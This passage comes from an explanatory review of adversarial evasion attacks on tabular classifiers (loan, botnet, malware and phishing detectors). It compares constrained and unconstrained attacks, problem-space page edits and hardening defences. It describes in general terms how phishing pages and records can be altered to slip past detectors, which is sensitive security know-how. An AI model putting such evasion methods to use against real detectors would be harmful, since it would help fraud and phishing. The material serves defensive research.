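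MoEvA2 decides which candidates survive by comparing them on all three objectives without adding them into one score. A candidate beats another only if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. For example, suppose one candidate is a valid application that the model still rejects, with a score of 0.7, a distance of 0.05 and a penalty of 0. A second has a score of 0.4, a distance of 0.1 and a penalty of 3, so the model accepts it but it breaks a rule. Neither beats the other, so both can survive, and a later candidate may combine the useful parts of each. A third, with a score of 0.75, a distance of 0.12 and a penalty of 4, loses to both and is likely to disappear.

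Because MoEvA2 needs only the model's score, it also works on random forests. The next table compares its valid success rates with the unchecked rates of the unconstrained attacks from the same experiments.

| Records | Model | Unconstrained attack, unchecked | MoEvA2, valid | Unconstrained figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | neural network | 22.20% (PGD) | 97.48% | too low |
| CTU-13 | neural network | 100% (PGD) | 100% | correct |
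| LCLD | random forest | 11.86% (Papernot) | 41.51% | too low |
| CTU-13 | random forest | 13.02% (Papernot) | 5.41% | undecided |
| Malware | random forest | 51.99% (Papernot) | 39.30% | undecided |
| URL | random forest | 11.25% (Papernot) | 31.89% | too low |

In the first row, the unconstrained attack missed more than three quarters of the loan applications that could have been validly altered to fool the model. Filtering out invalid examples made the error worse by cutting the measured success rate from 22.20% to zero. In the botnet row, PGD's 100% success rate was correct even though every record it produced was impossible, because each of the 389 original records also had a valid adversarial example within the budget. Filtering cut that correct figure to zero.

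These verdicts depend on the budgets matching. They match for the neural networks, because the study's appendix sets one $L_2$ budget per dataset and both attacks change only mutable columns. The appendix gives no separate budget for the Papernot attack, and the unchecked rates for random forests may include records outside the limit. Removing such records could only lower the Papernot rates, so the two "too low" verdicts for random forests hold unless that attack had a smaller budget than MoEvA2, and nothing in the study suggests it did. The undecided rows would stay undecided or become "too low".

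If the study had ended with C-PGD, the unconstrained attack would have seemed to overstate the danger on loans by a factor of two, since PGD's rate was 22.20% and C-PGD's was 9.85%. MoEvA2 shows that PGD understated the danger by a factor of at least four. The length of the search also matters. On the botnet network, MoEvA2 reached 12.92% after 100 generations, 99.48% after 500 and 100% after 1,000. If the search had stopped at 100 generations, PGD's rate would have looked almost eight times too high.

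### Repairing the record at every step

The 2021 results made gradients seem of little use on tables with complicated rules. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues traced C-PGD's weakness to its search method. C-PGD shrank its steps on a fixed schedule, regardless of the attack's progress. It always started from the original record and did not check between steps whether the altered record was valid.

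Constrained Adaptive PGD (CAPGD) starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and halves it only when progress stalls, for example when fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint have improved the objective. Each step keeps some of the previous step's direction (momentum). The attack runs once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget, in case every promising direction from the original leads to invalid records.

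CAPGD's repair step handles equalities with a single column on one side, such as "instalment = formula". After every move, it recalculates that column from the rest of the record. In the earlier example, where one gradient step left a loan of 9,600 with an instalment of 317.14, the repair changes the instalment to the correct 318.86 before the next step. In effect, the attack searches over loan amounts and computes the instalment from the formula.

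The solver in the 2021 study repaired each record only once, after PGD had finished. CAPGD repairs the record during the attack and calculates its next gradient on the repaired version, so it can adjust if the repair has undone some of its progress.

The team tested CAPGD on five neural network designs for tables: TabTransformer, TabNet, RLN, VIME and STG. The $L_2$ budget was 0.5 throughout, and robust accuracy counts invalid outputs as correctly classified. On phishing addresses, CAPGD cut TabTransformer's accuracy from 93.6% to 10.9%, so it found valid adversarial examples for about 88% of the addresses the model had classified correctly. On loans, it cut RLN's accuracy from 68.3% to 0.2%, while the version of C-PGD in the same comparison left it at 68.3%.

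Without the repair after every step, TabNet kept 30.4% accuracy on the loan data instead of 6.3%. On phishing and intensive-care records, leaving out the repair made almost no difference. This fits how the repair works, since the loan data has the repayment formula and several other equalities. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports how often each attack's examples satisfied each loan rule. CAPGD's examples satisfied all five equalities every time, while MoEvA2's satisfied one of them only 8.2% of the time.

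On botnet traffic, CAPGD changed nothing. All five designs kept exactly the accuracy that they had without an attack.

### The botnet detectors under a longer search

Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first and then runs MoEvA2 on the records where CAPGD failed. This saves time because CAPGD takes seconds, while MoEvA2 often takes a minute or more. It also succeeds on more records than either attack alone. Across all the datasets and models, Simonetto and colleagues counted 477 records on which only CAPGD succeeded and 953 on which only MoEvA2 did, in a comparison that also included a third attack based on graph search. Each attack's success rate was therefore lower than the true rate under the constraints.

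For the botnet data, CAA's results depended heavily on the length of the evolutionary search. The table gives robust accuracy.

| Model | No attack | CAPGD | CAA, 100 generations | CAA, 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 0.2% |
| RLN | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

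In the main results, which use 100 generations, RLN looks almost as safe as TabTransformer. But RLN's accuracy fell to 24.1% at 200 generations and to zero at 1,000.

The team switched groups of rules on and off to find out why gradients fail on this data. The 360 rules consist of 324 ordering rules (for example, a minimum on a port cannot exceed the maximum), 34 caps on packet size, and two equalities. Each equality requires two sums of packet counts to match, and the sums cover 90 columns in all.

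With only the packet-size caps in force, CAPGD cut VIME's accuracy from 95.1% to zero. With only a random tenth of the ordering rules in force, accuracy fell to 11.3%. It fell to 37.8% with a quarter of those rules and to 93.2% with half, and did not fall at all with the full set of 324. One of the sum equalities alone was enough to stop CAPGD. The repair step cannot fix violations of that equality because neither side of it is a single column.

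TabNet is the clearest case of rules that stop one attack without protecting the model. With all 360 rules enforced, CAPGD could not make TabNet misclassify any of the records it had classified correctly, but CAA made it misclassify all of them.

STG's accuracy under CAA, by contrast, stayed at 95.3% for every subset of rules tested, including the packet-size caps alone, and TabTransformer's never fell below 94.3%. So the rules are probably not the main obstacle to attacking these two models. Raising the $L_2$ budget tenfold, to 5.0, brought TabTransformer down to 86.5% and did not affect STG. The models may be robust to changes of this size, or both parts of CAA may be poorly suited to attacking them. The inequalities are consistent with either explanation.

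### How far the constraint-aware rates fall short

Several results in the 2024 study show that even CAA misses valid examples. Any record within a distance of 1.0 is also within 5.0, so a larger budget cannot make a model safer. But on loans, STG's measured accuracy rose from 38.5% at a budget of 1.0 to 48.9% at 5.0, so CAA must have missed valid examples for at least a tenth of the loans at the larger budget.

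Longer searches can also weaken an attack. TabTransformer's accuracy on loans rose from 7.9% at 100 generations to 10.5% at 1,000, apparently because MoEvA2 discarded valid adversarial examples while trading off its three objectives. With a population ten times as large, MoEvA2's success rate rose steadily.

In another example, a direct attack with MoEvA2 on a random forest loan classifier reduced its accuracy from 64.3% to 22.3%. Adversarial examples made against one of the neural networks reduced it to 5.3%. The direct attack was less effective even though it had access to the forest's own scores.

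Details of implementation may matter as much as the choice of attack. In the 2023 version, Simonetto and colleagues report that C-PGD cut RLN's accuracy on loans from 68.1% to 1.9%. In the 2024 paper, an attack with the same name, budget and number of steps had no effect on what appears to be the same model. The 2023 formula rescales the gradient to a fixed length before each step, whereas the 2024 formula multiplies the raw gradient by the step size. My guess is that the raw gradients are very small, in which case the later version may barely change the input. Whatever the cause, the 66-point gap shows that one implementation's failure to reduce accuracy is weak evidence that a model is robust.

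A 2021 result appears to favour the opposing view that rules protect a model. Simonetto and colleagues added artificial rules as a defence by creating extra yes/no columns, each recording whether exactly one of two important columns was at or above its average, and retraining the neural networks with these flags. An attacker who moved a column across its average then had to keep the flag consistent. MoEvA2's valid success rate fell from 97.48% to 80.43% on loans and from 100% to zero on botnet traffic.

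The zero comes from one attack, so it is as doubtful as any other zero. The flags may also have effectively tightened the attacker's budget. Changing a flag moves a column by 1, so if flags count towards the distance, a single change exceeds the loan budget of 0.2. The two networks would then not have faced the same attacker.

The high valid rates also depend on the attacker knowing the rules. Simonetto and colleagues tested attackers who had no access to the target model and prepared their examples on a substitute. Those who knew the rules succeeded against ordinarily trained models for loans and phishing addresses, even without any of the original training data, while those who didn't know them failed completely. The near-zero rate that filtering gives may be about right for attackers with neither the rules nor access to the model.

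On botnet traffic, attacks through a substitute model failed even when the attacker had the rules and the full training set. The attacks that succeeded there required many scores from the detector itself. A search of 1,000 generations, with 100 new candidates in each, needs about 100,000 scores per record.

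## The view that a rule-abiding record is still not a realistic attack

A valid record that fools a classifier is still only a row of numbers. MoEvA2 found such a record for every botnet record it attacked on the neural network, but nobody then made an infected machine send the traffic those rows describe. Some security researchers think this missing step separates a laboratory result from a threat. In their view, the attacker has to produce a real object with the right numbers, and the attack has to be worth the effort. The object also has to keep its purpose, so a phishing page must still collect passwords. Finally, the attacker has to know enough about the model to find the right numbers.

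On this view, neither the unchecked nor the valid success rate measures the danger. The valid rate can be too high because it may be impossible to build the objects the records describe, or too low because a real attacker doesn't have to stay within a researcher's perturbation budget.

### Why a record does not lead back to an object

A model's numerical inputs make up the feature space, and the real objects (pages, payments, programs) make up the problem space. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) defines a function $\varphi$ that maps an object $z$ to its record $x = \varphi(z)$. An attack in feature space produces a target record $x + \delta$. The attacker then needs an object with that record, and would like to invert $\varphi$ to find it.

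Turning a record back into an object is easy for images, because the record is more or less the picture itself and the attacker can set each pixel separately. For most other objects, $\varphi$ has no inverse. Thousands of different web pages have a 60-character address and 12 links, so those numbers do not determine a page, let alone one that works for phishing. Other records match no possible object. *CaFA* gives the example of a page on which 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites. Each percentage is possible by itself, but no page can have both, because an empty link leads nowhere. The record still counts as valid if nobody has written that rule down.

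Attackers therefore have to edit the object and see what record comes out. An edit rarely changes only the intended columns. A programmer who adds a function to an app, for example, may also have to import the components it depends on, and the classifier may read those too. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unintended changes side-effect features, $\eta$. If $T$ is the sequence of edits, the new record is

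$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

The side effects do not follow the gradient, so they may help the attacker or ruin the attack. The botnet experiments leave them out by holding constant the columns that do not describe sent traffic. On a real network, extra connections usually draw replies, which could change some of those columns.

### Conditions for attacking the real object

Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints that an edited object has to meet. The phishing examples here are only illustrations.

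| Constraint | Example for a phishing page |
|---|---|
| Available transformations | The phisher can edit the page but not the date on which someone registered the domain |
| Preserved semantics | The page still sends the victim's password to the phisher |
| Plausibility | A victim who looks at the page still takes it for the bank's |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The edits survive routine clean-up, such as the removal of unused code |

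Write $\Gamma$ for all four together, and $\Omega$, as before, for the rules on records. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on the real object can exist only if the feature space contains a valid adversarial example:

$$\exists\, \delta:\ x+\delta \models \Omega \ \text{ and }\ H(x+\delta) \neq y$$

This condition is necessary but not sufficient. An attack certainly exists if the attacker can also build an object for every valid record, with no side effects:

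$$\forall\, \delta \text{ with } x+\delta \models \Omega,\ \ \exists\, T \models \Gamma:\ \varphi(T(z)) = x+\delta$$

An attacker needs far less than that, because one misclassified record that somebody can build is enough. Most tabular problems probably fall between the two conditions, and for these the only way to find out whether the object can be built is to try to build it.

The first condition implies that $P^* \le C^*$, where $P^*$ is the share of records for which a real attack exists and $C^*$ is the true vulnerability under the rules, provided that $\Omega$ rules out nothing a real attacker could do. An $L_2$ budget of 0.2, however, is a researcher's choice and not a fact about loans or web pages. If real attackers can make larger changes, $P^*$ can exceed the experiment's $C^*$. A measured valid success rate can therefore be above or below $P^*$.

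Building the object is not always a serious obstacle. Pierazzi and colleagues used about 170,000 apps to attack DREBIN, a detector of Android malware, and a hardened version of it. Their attack only added working code from harmless apps, so the malware kept its functions. It produced thousands of evasive apps, taking a few minutes on average for each. DREBIN is an easier target than the loan or botnet models in one respect, because its features record whether an app contains a component, and an attacker can add a component without having to match an exact total. The attacker in the experiment also knew everything about the classifier.

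### Eleven phishing pages built by hand

*CaFA* includes a small test of whether people can edit real phishing sites to match the altered records an attack produces. The researchers took 11 recent phishing sites from PhishTank, a public archive. Their neural network had detected all 11 using ten features. They ran several attacks on the sites' records, then tried to edit the real address and page to match each altered record. They recorded whether this was possible and whether the network still detected the page.

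The best variants of the attack produced working pages that evaded the classifier for up to six of the 11 sites, or about 55%. The edited pages looked the same as the originals. Plain PGD did much worse, partly because some of its changes were impossible, such as giving an address a fractional number of characters.

*CaFA* learns rules between columns from the data, but the variant that enforced them did no better than one that only respected column types and changed as few features as possible. *CaFA* attributes this to subtle dependencies that the learned rules missed, such as those between different proportions of links. Changing a record to satisfy the learned rules could therefore still break a real one. Changing few features avoids some of these conflicts because the original record already satisfies every real rule, including those that were not learned.

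Six out of 11 is a rough estimate. If the 11 sites were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 83%. The attacker also had full access to the network, and the people who designed the attack built the pages themselves. Even so, this is direct evidence that some valid records correspond to pages somebody can build and some don't.

### The same detectors attacked through features and through pages

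Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) made a larger comparison in *SpacePhish*. They built 18 phishing detectors, one for each combination of two collections of web pages (Zenodo and δPhish), three kinds of model and three sets of features. The feature sets were 35 features of the address, 22 features of the page, and all 57 together. They trained each detector 50 times on different random splits of the data and based the attacks on 100 phishing pages from each collection.

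The attacks differ in where the attacker intervenes. A phisher can edit only the page and its address. An intruder who has broken into the detector can change the feature values directly. In one version, the values must still describe a possible page, because the detector checks them. In the other, the intruder changes the values after the checks, so they can describe an impossible page. These two versions roughly match the rule-abiding and unconstrained attacks of earlier sections, although they use informed guesses instead of gradients and have no perturbation budget.

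The extended version of the study, *Multi-SpacePhish* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024), gives the full figures. The table shows the percentage of phishing pages that detectors using all 57 features caught when attacks targeted both the address and the page. The "informed" phisher knows how the detector calculates the targeted features, while the "cheap" one knows only that it uses them.

| Pages | Model | No attack | Page edited, cheap | Page edited, informed | Features changed, checks passed | Features changed freely |
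|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenodo | logistic regression | 98% | 32% | 32% | 6% | 0% |
| Zenodo | random forest | 97% | 94% | 94% | 21% | 3% |
| Zenodo | neural network | 97% | 94% | 83% | 99% | 15% |
| δPhish | logistic regression | 86% | 36% | 63% | 32% | 0% |
| δPhish | random forest | 95% | 77% | 92% | 86% | 0% |
| δPhish | neural network | 95% | 84% | 87% | 82% | 4% |

The six detectors' average detection rate falls from 95% to 75% when an informed phisher edits the page, to 54% when an intruder changes features but keeps them consistent, and to 4% when the intruder ignores consistency. Testing only feature changes would have exaggerated the danger from phishers, and enforcing consistency would have removed only part of the exaggeration.

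The average hides large errors in both directions. For the random forest on Zenodo, the consistent feature changes cut detection to 21%, but the corresponding edits to real pages left it at 94%. For the neural network on the same pages, the feature changes suggested that the attack was harmless, but the real edits cut detection to 83%. The team tried to predict how an edit would change each feature and acknowledges that some predictions were wrong, so a record can pass every check and still differ from the one that the edit produces.

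Side effects sometimes made phishing pages easier to detect. One random forest that used only addresses caught 56% of the δPhish pages before the attack and 84% after it. The attackers could not have noticed this because they could not see the resulting feature values or the detector's output.

Apruzzese and colleagues summarise the effect of the easy edits as a loss of 3–10%. That is about right for the random forests that use only features of the page (90% to 88% on Zenodo and 95% to 84% on δPhish), but the logistic regression models in the table lost 50 points or more. They also describe some detectors as immune, citing the Zenodo random forest whose drop from 97% to 94% was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). "Immune" is too strong, because results varied so much between the 50 runs that they are also consistent with a true drop of about eight points.

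Small losses can still matter. The neural network on Zenodo also fell from 97% to 94%, this time a statistically significant drop, so the number of missed pages doubled. Phishers put up thousands of pages a day, so an easy trick that works a few times in a hundred may be worth using. Research papers seldom describe attacks with such low success rates. Apruzzese and colleagues opened their conference talk by asking whether anyone in the audience had ever read about an attack that was 3% effective.

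### When better page edits changed the result

Attacks on real pages can be much stronger than the 2022 figures suggest. Yuan and colleagues then tried 24 more ways of editing a page, some invisible to visitors and some obvious. The most effective invisible edit cut the δPhish random forest's detection rate from 94.5% to 3.7%. For the random forest that read only the page, detection fell from 94.7% to zero, a larger drop than some attacks caused by changing the features directly.

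So the mild results of 2022 were due to the edits the team chose, much as the failures on loans were due to PGD. The new figures are biased the other way because they show the best edit of each type, picked after the results were known. A phisher who can't query the detector wouldn't know which edit to use, but one who puts up many pages could try several edits and see which pages survive.

The team also tested the edits on eight detectors from a public evasion competition. The same invisible edit reduced two detectors' average confidence that a page was phishing from about 0.9 to 0.02, and reduced two others' to about 0.5. It had almost no effect on the other four, whereas a visible change of font colour lowered the confidence of all eight a little. Whether a real attack exists therefore depends on the detector, and a result for one detector is weak evidence about another.

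Apruzzese and colleagues also use their framework to defend older research that changed features directly. An intruder with write access to the detector doesn't need to build a page, so it doesn't matter that $\varphi$ has no inverse. Even impossible records are realistic for this intruder, so the unchecked success rate would hold. The argument is sound but covers few cases. Someone who can overwrite the features inside a detector could probably overwrite its output too, and gains little from an adversarial example. The researchers say that such access takes considerable resources and is unlikely in phishing.

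### What an attack costs and what it earns

Whether a change is worth making to an attacker is an economic question. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) argue that attacks on tabular data should not be limited by distance. Distance limits keep changes to images imperceptible, but if a fraudster making a 200-dollar payment switches from an Android phone to an iPhone, it is unclear whether that change is "perceptible", though it does cost money.

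They replace the distance with a cost $c(x, x^*)$, the amount that the attacker spends to turn record $x$ into $x^*$. The cost can differ between an increase and a decrease of the same size, and it can add up over several columns. The gain $g(x^*)$ is what a successful attack brings in. The attacker goes ahead only if the profit, or utility, reaches some margin $\tau$:

$$u(x^*) = g(x^*) - c(x, x^*) \ge \tau$$

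Suppose that getting past the detector costs 190 dollars and the fraudster wants a profit of at least 20. A payment of 200 dollars would leave only 10, so the attack isn't worthwhile, but a payment of 2,000 would leave 1,810. The fraudster can therefore spend up to 180 dollars on evasion for the small payment and 1,980 for the large one, whereas a single perturbation budget sets the same limit for both.

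A change that moves a record further can also cost an attacker less. Switching one category takes a record far outside the usual distance budget for loans, yet it may cost a fraudster almost nothing. The borrower who asks for a smaller loan to get a lower instalment stays well within the budget but gives up almost a tenth of the money he wanted. Experiments with a small $L_2$ budget may therefore leave out the changes that fraudsters would choose first, and in that respect understate the danger.

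Kireev and colleagues require changes to respect the domain's rules, but not to preserve the record's true class. They count an attack as a threat if the attacker reaches the goal with a possible record at an acceptable price. In tests on three datasets, they found that defences that treat every record as equally important can make a model less robust against attackers who care about profit. Defences designed for profit-seeking attackers worked well against both those attackers and attackers who value every record equally.

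Defenders do not know what attackers pay, but Kireev and colleagues argue that a lower bound on those costs is enough, since a model that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs. For the profit calculation, the defender would also need an upper bound on the attacker's gain. A bank may be able to supply one, because it knows the size of each payment.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

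Most of the attacks in earlier sections assume that the attacker has the model's parameters or can query it freely. Apruzzese and other co-authors from industry and academia disputed this assumption under the slogan "Real attackers don't compute gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) recounts that they could not identify any attacker who had used gradients to craft a real-world attack.

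*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detection. Outsiders cannot access a deployed detector's gradients, and its operators do not let them query it, so the paper considers simple changes, made blindly, the most practical attacks. This argument also supports the paper's own proposal to do without resource-intensive defences. Similarly, *PhishLang* (2024), which presents a phishing detector, holds that phishers prefer changes to the raw page that work against many detectors at once.

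*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) points out that models in practice are parts of larger systems, and that a real attacker has to get past the whole system. A loan application with a false income may satisfy every rule in the data and fool the model, but still fail when someone asks for a payslip. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) notes that adversarial examples are not the only method available, so an attacker may also leave the model alone.

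*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed publicly documented cases of supposedly real-world attacks, mainly from a list kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some cases, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wants. In others, academics had attacked real systems without malice, so it is unclear who would carry out such attacks maliciously. The test by Cartella and colleagues on a commercial fraud system is of this second type, so it shows that such an attack is possible but not that fraudsters carry it out.

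The point about gradients is narrower than the slogan suggests, because MoEvA2 works well without them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to the slogan by noting that an attacker could make random changes and keep the ones that work best, which is much the same attack with worse guesses. The real constraint is feedback from the detector. A phisher who gets none cannot run a search as long as MoEvA2's, but one who has a copy of the detector can. Google's browser runs its phishing filter on the user's own computer, and Apruzzese and colleagues cite earlier researchers who defeated that filter after more than 24 hours of constant queries.

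### The case for testing on features anyway

*CaFA* notes that no known technique generates attacks on real objects across domains, so each field needs its own experts and tools. An attack on features runs on any table once someone has written down the rules. For some data, it is the only option. In the IEEE-CIS card payment data, for example, the column meanings are secret, so outsiders could not construct the payment that a record describes.

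Feature-space tests are also quick and easy to repeat. *CaFA* edited 11 sites by hand, while CAPGD processes a batch of records in seconds. Phishing pages disappear quickly, and later researchers often can't retrieve them, but a table stays the same, so two teams can compare attacks on identical records.

A defender also has reasons to assume a stronger attacker than any seen so far. Pierazzi and colleagues assume an attacker with full knowledge of the model, following the old principle from cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the design secret. They also warn of "adversarial malware as a service", in which one skilled person automates an attack and sells it to people who could not have devised it, so the buyers don't need to compute gradients. The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because a page that slips past a detector doesn't show how its maker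 found the right edits.

However, Apruzzese and colleagues point out that defending against such an attacker typically lowers a detector's ordinary performance, and that in security work even 1% more false alarms does harm. They would rather defenders start with the attacks that are most likely to happen.

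## The view that unrealistic examples remain useful for defence

An attack that is a poor measure of a model's vulnerability may still produce useful training examples. Adversarial hardening trains a model on correctly labelled adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. Supporters of using unrealistic examples this way accept that an impossible loan application poses no threat, but ask whether training on such applications also helps a model resist adversarial applications that are possible.

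Unrealistic examples appeal to defenders mostly because they are easier and faster to generate. PGD runs on any neural network without an expert to write down the rules that realistic examples must follow, while a realistic attack needs that expert and often a lot of computing time. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) found that realistic attacks were 3.8 to 22,650 times slower per example. One of them, AIMED, rewrites Windows malware and runs each new version in an isolated environment to check that it still works, which takes one to two minutes per file. At that speed, generating 10,000 training examples would take one to two weeks on a single machine.

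Adversarial training is already the most common defence for tabular models. The 2025 literature review by Dyrmishi and colleagues found it or a variant in 18 studies, but also that researchers seldom test defended models thoroughly.

### Why impossible records might teach something

Standard adversarial training chooses the model's weights $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \epsilon} \ell(h_\theta(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

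The inner maximisation finds the altered record within the budget that gives the model the highest loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. In practice, an attack such as PGD approximates the inner maximisation.

The rules only remove candidates, so a model that correctly classifies every record within the budget, valid or not, also correctly classifies the valid ones. The defender would not need to know the rules.

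Real training falls short of this. PGD finds one bad record near each original, so the model may learn to handle the kind of record PGD finds and stay weak elsewhere. The argument also doesn't cover an attacker who exceeds the training budget. And the model may lose accuracy on genuine records while learning to handle impossible ones. That loss is hard to justify in fraud detection if, as Zeng and colleagues note, a system can often reject invalid records before they reach the model.

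### Botnet detectors hardened with PGD

For each of three tasks, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues hardened one model on unrealistic examples and another on realistic ones, then tested both against realistic attacks.

| Task | Model | Unrealistic training attacks | Realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet detection | neural network | PGD | FENCE |
| Malware detection | random forest | PGD, MoEvA2 with and without rules | AIMED |
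| Text classification | DistilBERT, a small language model | DeepWordBug | TextFooler, PWWS |

The botnet data came from three parts of CTU-13, each with traffic from a different botnet. None of the PGD examples satisfied the rules, and all of the FENCE examples did. The next table gives accuracy on botnet records under the FENCE attack and ROC AUC without an attack. ROC AUC is the chance that the model scores a random botnet record as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing would give 50%.

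| Botnet | Training | Accuracy under FENCE | ROC AUC, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | ordinary | 0% | 97.54% |
| Neris | PGD | 100% | 97.30% |
| Neris | FENCE | 100% | 96.61% |
| Rbot | ordinary | 84.85% | 63.52% |
| Rbot | PGD | 100% | 63.52% |
| Rbot | FENCE | 100% | 59.64% |
| Virut | ordinary | 70.84% | 79.96% |
| Virut | PGD | 100% | 78.75% |
| Virut | FENCE | 100% | 71.91% |

(The paper's closing discussion gives 99.70% for botnets, a figure left over from an earlier version.)

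Training on impossible traffic protected the detectors from FENCE as well as training on FENCE's own examples did, and it reduced their ordinary performance less. Neris is the most informative case, because its detector was good and FENCE's attacks had always succeeded against it. The Rbot detector's robustness matters less, because that detector was not much better than guessing.

I don't think the 100% proves that the detectors are safe. ROC AUC depends only on how a model ranks records, so a detector that had started giving every record a higher malicious score could keep the same ROC AUC, catch every altered botnet record and raise many more false alarms. The table doesn't report a false-alarm rate, so it can't rule this out. FENCE also follows gradients, as PGD does, and the TabNet result under CAA showed that a failed gradient attack is weak evidence of robustness on this kind of data.

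FENCE is also the least realistic of the "realistic" attacks. It changes features under rules meant to guarantee that matching traffic exists, whereas AIMED produces a working program. So the one complete success came where the training and test attacks were most alike.

### Malware and text

The malware forest gained almost nothing from retraining on PGD or MoEvA2 examples. Before retraining, it detected 76.25% of the files that AIMED had altered. Retraining on PGD examples raised detection to 76.83%, a gain of roughly six files out of about 1,069. Retraining on MoEvA2 examples lowered it to 75.75% with the rules enforced and 75.35% without them, while retraining on AIMED's own examples raised it to 95.24%. All of these runs used 1,500 malware files to make the training examples, and using 6,000 for the attacks that need less compute didn't help.

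Every MoEvA2 example satisfied the stated rules, compared with 2% of examples from the version without rules. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues still call MoEvA2 unrealistic here, because nobody can be sure that a working program matching the record exists. Obeying the rules made no visible difference to the defence.

But the training examples were also much closer to the originals than AIMED's. Raising PGD's budget above 0.1 did not move its examples any further away, and they stayed well short of AIMED's largest changes. MoEvA2 also used a budget of 0.1. The forest may have failed because it was not trained on changes as large as AIMED's, and the experiment cannot separate this effect from that of unrealistic training examples.

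In text classification, DeepWordBug, an attack that takes little compute, swaps characters, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". TextFooler replaces words with near-synonyms, giving "faintly executed comedy". A spelling and grammar checker filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples and 7.31% of TextFooler's. PWWS also substitutes synonyms, and it is the fairest test because no model trained on it.

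| Texts | Accuracy under PWWS, ordinary training | Trained on DeepWordBug | Trained on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 12.22% | 19.57% | 27.51% |
| Tweets | 18.45% | 28.01% | 44.95% |
| News | 32.37% | 39.87% | 45.72% |

The misspelled sentences gave 36% to 56% of the improvement that the realistic ones did. Training for 20 passes through the data instead of five did not close the gap.

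### Direction, distance and altered features

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues think unrealistic examples help when they resemble realistic ones in the direction and distance they move a record and in the features they alter.

They measure direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two changes in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. For the botnets, the similarity between PGD and FENCE was 0.88 for Neris, 0.97 for Rbot and 0.90 for Virut. For malware, each unrealistic attack had a similarity of only 0.39 to AIMED. These results fit the success on botnets and the failure on malware, but they do not explain why protection was only partial for text, where the similarity was 0.89 for film reviews and 0.92 for tweets, slightly above Neris.

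Distance explains the results less well. On the paper's "aggressiveness" score, FENCE averaged 0.49 for Neris and 0.54 for Virut, while PGD averaged 0.12 and 0.13. The paper treats the two attacks' scores as similar, but FENCE's are about four times as high, and hardening still worked. In the text experiments, the distances were nearly equal.

The overlap in features is more convincing, at least for botnets. PGD altered every mutable column a little and FENCE left most of them alone, but both changed the same column most, the number of bytes sent from port 443, which normally carries encrypted web traffic. A detector that learns to rely less on that column should resist both attacks, whether or not the other columns are consistent with each other. For malware, the attacks that need little computation altered either a small set of features or almost all of them, unlike AIMED.

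For text, the paper also reports that TextFooler's examples are more spread out than DeepWordBug's in the model's internal representation, by a factor of about two for offensive tweets but only 6% for inoffensive ones.

Three tasks are too few to support this general explanation. They differed in the type of model, the hardening procedure and the size of the changes, and the researchers looked for the explanation after seeing the results. A better test would keep one model and one budget and vary only how closely the training examples resemble the realistic ones. The paper's claim that examples which don't help at a small scale "will never do" so is based on increases of up to four times. Its more modest advice to try unrealistic examples is reasonable for a defender who can check the result against some realistic attacks.

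### Hardening on valid examples

Training on valid examples does not guarantee robustness either. In a 2021 study, Simonetto and colleagues retrained models on valid examples from MoEvA2, then attacked them with MoEvA2 again, with four times the attack budget used in training.

| Records | Model | MoEvA2's success before | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTU-13 | neural network | 100% | 0.8% |
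| LCLD | neural network | 97.48% | 85.20% |
| LCLD | random forest | 41.51% | 3.90% |
| CTU-13 | random forest | 5.41% | 4.67% |
| Malware | random forest | 39.30% | 37.69% |
| URL | random forest | 31.89% | 22.14% |

The same defence almost eliminated the attack on one network but barely reduced its success rate on another. The loan network had trained only on examples made from loans that both C-PGD and MoEvA2 could attack. Without that restriction, MoEvA2's success rate fell slightly further, to 82.00%. Retraining did slow MoEvA2, which needed about 100 generations instead of 12 to succeed on 84% of the loans.

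The malware row casts doubt on the idea that unrealistic training examples explain the AIMED result. Retraining a malware forest on MoEvA2's examples hardly protected it even from MoEvA2, so the same kind of training might have failed against AIMED however realistic the examples were.

The strength of the training attack mattered as well. When Simonetto and colleagues retrained the loan network on C-PGD's examples, using the same number of examples from the same original loans, MoEvA2's success rate was still 94.90%. Both attacks produced valid examples, but those from MoEvA2, the stronger attack, protected the model better.

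The study has no model hardened on ordinary PGD examples, so it can't show that valid examples make better training material than invalid ones. The closest comparison is the malware experiment with and without MoEvA2's rules, where neither version helped. Neither study tested a PGD-hardened botnet detector against MoEvA2, which would be a much harder test than FENCE.

### Tabular foundation models and other recent work

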